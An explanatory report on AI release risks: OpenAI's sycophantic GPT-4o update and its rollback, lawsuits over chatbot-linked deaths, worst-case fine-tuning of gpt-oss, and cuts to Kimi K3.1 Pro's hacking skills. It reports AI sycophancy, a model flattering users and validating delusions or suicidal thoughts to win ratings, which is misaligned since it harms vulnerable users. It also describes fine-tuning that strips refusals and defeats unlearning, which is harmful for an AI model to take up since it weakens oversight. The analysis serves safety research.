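In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. People in a small trial had liked it. After the full release, users complained that the model praised almost any idea they typed, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentioned reports that it supported delusions and destructive plans. Most of the people it flattered were asking ordinary questions, and they could get a harmful answer without breaking any rule.

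This behaviour is called sycophancy. A sycophantic model flatters people or agrees with them to gain their approval, even when that is against their interest. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* traces it to training, in which a model can learn to give answers that raters like more but that are no better. OpenAI said the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

### How the model learned to flatter

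OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, 2025, and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, three days later. To make an update, OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score each answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

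The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

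Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a reckless business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 1.0. If approval has 10 percent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.85 to 0.64. A change that adds 20 percentage points to approval's weight leaves the frank answer narrowly ahead, at 0.75 to 0.72. A second change that adds another 20 points puts the flattering answer ahead, at 0.80 to 0.65. A developer who tested either change alone would have seen the frank answer win.

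### The tests it passed

| Check before release | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | No obstacle to the launch | They mostly concerned malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers |
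| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Ratings and usage did not reveal sycophancy in enough detail |

OpenAI gave some consideration to vulnerable users, since its safety tests included questions about suicide and health. Its staff had also discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had told the expert testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the favourable results from users. It went with the users' results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

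The trial's participants already used ChatGPT and presumably resembled the people who would get the update next, which was an advantage over the early access programmes for GPT-3 and Bing. Its weakness was that OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to help judge it, so a model that had learned to win approval at the user's expense would do well in the trial.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation, to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could reverse the release because it hosted the model, but neither of its posts includes an estimate of how many people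 the update had already harmed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### A known risk without a test

OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen less of this a year earlier, and such use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

OpenAI had warnings about this risk before the update. Its product safety team had worried about emotional attachment to chatbots in 2021, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. A month before the update, the introduction to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, described "social reward hacking", in which a model exploits human social cues, for example through sycophancy, to raise its ratings. OpenAI acknowledged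 that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its release process. Somebody in the company had therefore predicted roughly what went wrong, but the people deciding on the release had no test results based on that prediction.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy and said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised to explain even small updates, because it had expected this one to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

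### What the OpenAI–MIT research measured

Phang and colleagues combined an analysis of real ChatGPT use with a randomised trial. In the analysis, software searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the model calling someone by a pet name. No person read the conversations. The team focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared randomly chosen users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the feature on at least one day.

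Most of the roughly 6,000 power users, who mainly spoke English, rarely or never triggered most of the detectors. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. In a survey that received 4,076 replies, power users were slightly more likely than other respondents to regard ChatGPT as a friend, but only a minority of either group did. Phang and colleagues warn that an average for the whole platform could hide any effects on the few who trigger the detectors often. The April trial had this weakness because it relied on aggregate ratings.

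*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full. The researchers asked participants to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished.

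People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, after adjustment for their starting scores. Participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, so this association doesn't establish that chatting caused the changes. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.217, which means time accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation. People who socialised less at the start also tended to use the chatbot more, so heavy use may isolate people, isolated people may turn to a chatbot, or both.

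The random assignment gives better evidence about voices and topics. For a given amount of use, people assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but the advantage faded with longer daily use. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier and less dependent than those free to choose their topics. Adjusting for time spent could bias these comparisons, because the assigned mode itself affected how long people talked. They used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text.

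On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. It also ended before the April update and did not compare a sycophantic model with a frank one, so although it gave OpenAI reason to watch its heaviest users, it could not show how several days of flattery would affect them.

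### The October estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what percentage of users showed signs of a crisis in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted two of the three percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The third can be converted the same way.

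| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows add up to almost 3 million, but some people appear in more than one, so the true total is lower. The estimates are also sensitive to detection errors. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce about 800,000 false alarms, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases, and that its figures might change significantly.

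These figures count people for whom a bad answer could be especially dangerous, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are in crisis for reasons unrelated to it, and some may have found the conversation helpful.

Such conversations are far more common than the one-in-a-million harms that a small trial would almost certainly miss, although OpenAI called them extremely rare. At 0.15 percent, a random group of 10,000 weekly users would include about 15 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning. An ordinary user trial could therefore include people in serious distress, and the developer might not notice unless it looked for them. Looking for them is also ethically difficult. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, which is hard to reconcile with a routine product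 trial.

### The safeguards

OpenAI had announced some protections in September 2025, a week after the first wrongful-death suit. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before answering, which it said followed safety guidelines more consistently. It also planned stronger protections for teenagers and a way to add trusted contacts. By late October it had expanded access to crisis lines, added reminders to take breaks, and retrained its default model, a version of GPT-5, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It had also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models.

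OpenAI estimated that the retrained model broke its guidelines 65 percent less often in conversations about suicide or severe mental illness, and about 80 percent less often where users showed emotional reliance. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91 percent of its answers met the guidelines, compared with 77 percent for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians judged 39 to 52 percent fewer of its answers undesirable than GPT-4o's, although they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

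These are large improvements if the measurements are sound, but OpenAI did the measuring itself, mostly against its own guidelines. The measurements also cover only what ChatGPT wrote, so they can't show whether fewer people were harmed.

### The lawsuits

The Raine family of California filed the first wrongful-death suit in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The complaint calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

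Adam Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents object to GPT-4o as a whole, so restoring an earlier version of the model would not have addressed their complaint, even if it completely fixed April's problem. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary from the time, noted that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before the update made matters worse, and that nobody knew how often this happened.

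Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33.

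A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because under strict product liability a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, while the families argue that design choices that put emotional intimacy above safety are product defects. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) considers the outcome unclear, because courts have usually treated software as a service. The coordinated cases are still at an early stage. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. The ruling concerned the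 overlap with state proceedings and did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, four months after Florida did. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

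OpenAI has admitted that the April update was sycophantic, that the company had no release test for sycophancy and that it should have listened to its testers. These admissions do not prove that OpenAI knew GPT-4o was dangerous when it launched the model in May 2024, or that the model caused anyone's death. Chat records can show what ChatGPT wrote to a person, but it is much harder to show what that person would have done without it, particularly if they were already unwell.

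One of the newer lawsuits concerns conversations after OpenAI had introduced its safeguards. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when his son expressed suicidal thoughts. If that is accurate, the safeguards failed in his case, though a single case cannot show how often they fail.

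In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The case involves neither suicide nor emotional attachment. A forecast that begins by listing malicious users and their aims would miss it, and a filter for criminal requests would not catch a patient's questions about her own prescription. To anticipate such a case, a developer would have to start from the ordinary questions people ask a chatbot and consider what happens to them if they trust a bad answer.

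## Open weights: LLaMA, gpt-oss and releases that cannot be undone

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model, and in 2022 and 2023 two companies lost that ability earlier than they had planned.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets people copy files from one another without a central server that anyone could shut down. Meta had approved recipients case by case, but each received a complete copy. If each recipient had a 0.5 percent chance of passing the files on, the chance of at least one leak would be 22 percent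 with 50 recipients and more than 99 percent with 1,000.

The weights of Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after the hosted launch. Stability AI mainly lost time to see how people used the image generator before it published the weights. Twelve days is a short time for this, since Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects usually takes several weeks and sometimes years. Solaiman still considers gated downloads a useful but unreliable barrier.

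### What others will turn the model into

Besides not knowing who will use a model or how, a developer that publishes its weights does not know what other people will turn it into. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model into Alpaca, an assistant that follows instructions, for less than $600. Meta had tested LLaMA as a model that continues text, so the results were a poor guide to how Alpaca would behave.

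*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts the people who modify a model into four groups by what they can do. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain all of it and build software around it. The best-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's.

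Few people belong to the last two groups, but a single professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. However, computing costs limit who can run or retrain the largest models, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups.

According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), standard tests often miss the damage when well-meaning people weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Products built on one open model may all inherit the same flaw, and each product's maker has to decide whether to install a correction.

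Licences offer little protection against misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although the licence prohibited military use. A company can't sue a business for breaking its terms until it knows about the breach.

### Marginal risk in six steps

To judge whether a particular release is a mistake, we also need to know its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. People could write spam and break into computers before they had language models, and many can now use other models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk. The table applies it to phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords.

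| Step | Question | Applied to phishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what with the model? | Criminals use a downloaded model to write convincing messages to office workers |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models? | Criminals already write such messages by hand or with hosted chatbots |
| 3. Existing defences | What limits the harm now? | Spam filters, browser warnings and second login steps, which work however a message was written |
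| 4. Marginal risk | What evidence is there that the open model adds harm? | A comparison of success rates with and without the model, against the same defences |
| 5. New defences | How easily could people defend themselves against the added harm? | Email companies can update their filters, though messages tailored to one person are harder to recognise |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions could change the answer? | How many new criminals the model attracts, and how others modify it |

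An invented example shows why the last step matters. Suppose 100 gangs each send 10,000 phishing messages and trick 50 people, for a total of 5,000 victims. With a new open model, each gang tricks 55 people with the same number of messages, and phishing becomes easy enough that 20 more gangs start. The total rises to 6,600 victims, so the marginal risk is 1,600. Better messages from the original gangs account for only 500 of these. A developer that compared only the quality of messages would miss the new gangs' 1,100 victims, more than two thirds of the added harm.

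Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the framework to published studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. Many studies had shown that a model could help with something harmful but had not checked how much a search engine would have helped. The marginal risk could therefore be large or small. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that such comparisons can mislead because they need a shared baseline, which analysts often have trouble establishing.

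### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, even though determined attackers would modify that version.

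The team imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker and using OpenAI's best training methods, the researchers produced one version that almost never refused and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They described their methods only in outline and did not release the modified models.

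They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open Chinese models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to simulate an attacker who had found a way around its safeguards. They compared the hacking results only with o3.

| Test | Human experts | gpt-oss after training for maximum ability |
|---|---|---|
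| Long answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | One point above o3, comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Not measured | Below o3, with no clear gain over the original gpt-oss |
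| Attacks on simulated computer networks | Not measured | 0% without hints, like every model tested |

In the first test, the ordinary gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. A developer that tested only the released version would have reported a harmless result, even though a modified copy could outscore the experts. The modified copy scored higher partly because it no longer refused and partly because it was better at biology. In four other tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

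Special training helped much less with hacking. The original model had not refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far an attacker could get by simply trying again. They modelled the share of puzzles solved within *k* attempts as

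1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*),

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *α* reflects how much the model repeats its own mistakes. If attempts were independent, *α* would be 1, and a model with a 20 percent chance each time would pass 75 percent after seven attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 to reach 75 percent on the professional puzzles. That many failures would probably expose someone attacking a live system. They would matter much less to a well-funded group searching published code for flaws on its own machines.

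These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. The company had already judged that o3 was below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, so it seemed to fall below the threshold too. Wallace and colleagues considered the marginal risk small because at least one existing open model nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, though they acknowledged that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology.

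### The developer's worst case and the world's

A company can test only the attacks it thinks of and can carry out. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they might have underestimated gpt-oss. Their specialist training data were limited, their software tools were basic, and they did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training the model. Most of the tests also used harmless substitutes for the real tasks. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

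OpenAI replies that its researchers had better methods than most attackers and that the obvious improvements made little difference. In hacking, none of the additional techniques they tried gained more than four percentage points. They also did not modify the rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added, which makes their comparison cautious in this respect.

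This is persuasive about attackers in 2025 but less so about later ones, who can apply better tools to the same weights. For example, a model that failed because it managed its time badly may do better inside a program that manages time for it, and OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss if that happens.

Comparing each release with existing open models raises a different problem, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers publish models in turn, each scoring three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they have raised the score by 30 points. OpenAI's comparisons between successive versions of GPT-2 had the same weakness, although one company controlled that whole series.

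Open models quickly became better at hacking in 2026. The US standards agency NIST reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on software flaws, and outperformed GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in this field as of June. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, according to TechInformed. Kimi K3 was far behind the closed models. On 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained full control, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

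Wallace and colleagues anticipated the problem and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of modest releases does not add up to a dangerous level of risk. Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend. Both proposals are sensible, but a developer that stops at a fixed limit cannot remove the models that others have already published, and a competitor may publish the next one anyway. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous, because developers share no standard.

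### Profiles of attackers and ranges of modified versions

Two proposals from 2026 would make worst-case tests depend less on what one company imagines. Zhang wants developers to describe the attackers they have in mind before running any tests, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance. Each profile would cover the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time.

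OpenAI described its imagined attacker's skill, data, infrastructure and money, but not how many months the attacker could spend. A complete profile would let readers see whether two companies had tested for the same threat and which attackers a company had left out, such as a patient group with little money. Zhang's proposal covers only hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it would not help a developer anticipate ordinary fraud or harm to well-meaning users.

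Tse and colleagues ask developers to assess a range of possible modified versions of a model, including compressed versions, mergers with other models and fine-tuned versions. Safeguards that survive one kind of modification may fail under another. They cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. They therefore argue that developers should set a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open models than for hosted ones.

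The framework then sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for modified versions, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage access, and in the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, others have to respond, such as hosting sites and the people defending likely targets.

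Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then other users got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights last. Z.AI could therefore act on the results of the earlier stages before anyone had a permanent copy, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2. But the partners and API customers used the model with its safeguards in place, so their use could reveal little about what people would later do with the weights.

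### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to prevent a dangerous ability from forming. Moonshot, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026 and promised to publish the weights by November 4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as that training progressed. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming tasks.

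Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). To measure the effect of cutting the model's hacking ability, it compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The models had to produce working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and had three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) collects the scores, which are Moonshot's own.

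| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. But they removed only about a sixth of its gain over Kimi K3, and a model that completes four out of five tasks is still very useful to an attacker.

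OpenAI had seen even less effect from a milder measure. It had roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Tse and colleagues are more optimistic about filtering. They cite studies in which models that had never seen the hazardous material resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models whose developers had added safeguards after training. These findings are compatible, since a model can still learn plenty about a subject from half the material. Moonshot started from Kimi K3 and could not remove what that model had already learned. It also had good reason to keep the model's programming skill, which carries over to hacking.

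The 81 percent figure applies to the model as Moonshot published it. A skilled team could train its own copy further, and Moonshot's comparison does not measure how much of the lost ability that could restore. OpenAI designed its test of gpt-oss to answer that kind of question.

Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, for example by letting organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot may also have had legal reasons for caution, because a week before the announcement China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws.

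On Moonshot's own test, the model would have set a record for open models without the cuts, but the released version scored below DeepSeek's. By that measure, the release added nothing to the hacking ability already available for download. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a different result in its own tests, in which a model has to break into simulated networks over many steps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched one of Anthropic's restricted hosted models from June on three new networks, a level no open model had reached before. Neither model completed the hardest network.

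Both results show that K3.1 Pro did not extend the absolute frontier, because Anthropic had stronger models by then. They differ on whether it extended the frontier for open models, the comparison that determines its marginal risk. AISI published its findings in December, after the weights were out. Moonshot's schedule had given outsiders 12 days to test the hosted version before the deadline for publishing the weights, the same time Stability AI had before its leak.

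## Predicted misuse compared with recorded misuse

Tests like those of Kimi K3.1 Pro measure what a model could do for an attacker, but not how many people will use it that way or what else people will try. Researchers were predicting how people would misuse AI before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and two of the best-known sets of predictions are now old enough to compare with what has happened since.

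### Two sets of forecasts

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) considered how AI might be misused over about the next five years, to early 2023. Its 26 authors, who drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford, expected AI to do work that had required skilled people, making attacks cheaper so that more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets. They also expected attacks to be more effective, more precisely aimed, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves. Two of them, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, later worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI, which may explain why the company had such similar worries in 2019.

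Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, considered a narrower question, the effect of machine-written text on covert campaigns to sway opinion. Researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory had brought together 30 experts in October 2021 to discuss it. Goldstein and colleagues predicted that more kinds of people would produce propaganda, that firms for hire would become more important, and that campaigns would grow and their usual tactics would get cheaper. They also expected more persuasive messages and new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with one person at a time. They thought campaigns would become harder to discover, because investigators often find them through copied and pasted text and a model can word every post differently.

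Goldstein and colleagues listed several unknowns that could change this picture, including when easy-to-use tools for generating text would become available to the public. ChatGPT was released only weeks before their report came out.

Neither Brundage and colleagues nor Goldstein and colleagues attached probabilities to their predictions, so they can't be scored the way a weather forecaster's can be over many days. Brundage and colleagues said their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", and that some might not be technically possible within five years. Goldstein and colleagues came closest to a firm prediction when they judged with high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations. A prediction that something "may" happen can never be wrong, so anyone who wants to score these reports has to choose the tests already knowing what happened. Reasonable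 tests are whether anybody did the predicted thing, whether it became common, and whether it had the predicted effect. A prediction could pass the first test but fail the third if, for example, someone faked a recording of a president and it changed no votes.

### The elections of 2024

Up to two billion people were due to vote in 2024, and many observers expected AI to cause trouble. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey in which 86 percent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. This concern indicates what experts thought was worth preparing for, but not necessarily what they expected to happen, because people also worry about unlikely things.

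Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, found much less misuse than these worries suggested. Its report *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) says that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation during the year's major elections. Meta also removed about 20 new covert influence operations in 2024. It found that generative AI had only slightly increased such operations' productivity and output, and that most of those it has disrupted struggled to attract a genuine audience. Its investigators could still find these operations because they look for suspicious behaviour by groups of accounts, whatever the accounts post. Varied wording, which Goldstein and colleagues expected to hide campaigns, mainly hampers investigators who search for repeated text.

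Meta had an interest in reporting that its defences were sufficient, but outside counts were also low. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined every use of AI in a database that WIRED had compiled on the year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI-generated presenters to avoid government retribution. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases.

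Most of the fakes didn't involve AI. The essay cites the News Literacy Project, which found seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, as AI-made items in the American campaign. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. The American ratio means AI accounted for about one in eight of these fakes. Meta's figure of less than 1 percent is far lower, but the two are compatible because fact-checkers also assess false claims that come without any faked picture or recording.

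The best-known American case was a phone message in a cloned version of President Biden's voice that told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact, the street magician who made it said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1. If a human impersonator had charged $300, AI would have saved $299, a trivial amount next to the $6 million fine for the political consultant who hired the magician. The consultant also faced 13 felony charges. Nobody repeated the trick, and AI did not drive two of the most prominent falsehoods in the campaign's final weeks, about pet-eating and about the government's response to two hurricanes.

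The Alan Turing Institute found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the year's elections in Europe. VICE reports that they had little impact because the people who saw them already agreed with what they said.

Simon and Altay argue that this is unsurprising because mass persuasion is difficult whatever tools a campaign uses. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. A later experiment tested an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters and found small effects on turnout. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people. But if ordinary campaign messages change almost no votes, matching their effectiveness won't let AI-generated messages change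 many.

This argument is good for advertisements and mass messaging but weaker for long personal conversations with a chatbot, which the older experiments did not test. An average effect near zero could also matter in a close race. For example, a campaign that swayed 0.05 percent of five million voters would change 2,500 votes. Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic countries, so it has little bearing on governments that use AI against their own citizens, another danger that Brundage and colleagues described.

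### What people used generative AI for

Research on elections is a poor guide to misuse in general, because the researchers look for political material. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Google, including its DeepMind and Jigsaw units, covered misuse of all kinds. They gathered 191 cases from news reports, blogs and social media between January 2023 and March 2024, and sorted them by tactic and goal. One case could involve several tactics, so the classification contains 249 tactic-goal pairs.

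Attempts to influence public opinion accounted for 66 of these pairings, or 27 percent. Making money from products and services came next with 51, followed by scams and fraud with 45. Another 37 were research demonstrations, 16 were harassment and three were cyberattacks. Most cases required little technical skill.

Goldstein and colleagues had expected propagandists to use models to mass-produce content. Marchal and colleagues found people using AI to increase or automate their output, but linked this tactic to profit 14 times and to opinion manipulation only five times. Much of the output consisted of poor-quality articles, books and product advertisements. OpenAI had also prepared for people to use GPT-3 for propaganda, but found them using it for spam.

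Some of the propaganda came from conventional politicians. Consultants to a Philadelphia sheriff used AI to invent favourable news stories for her campaign website. In Argentina, campaign staff altered pictures and videos of their presidential candidate, in some cases to show him as a soldier in battle. A developer that watches for foreign agents and fake accounts could easily overlook a paying customer who works for a candidate.

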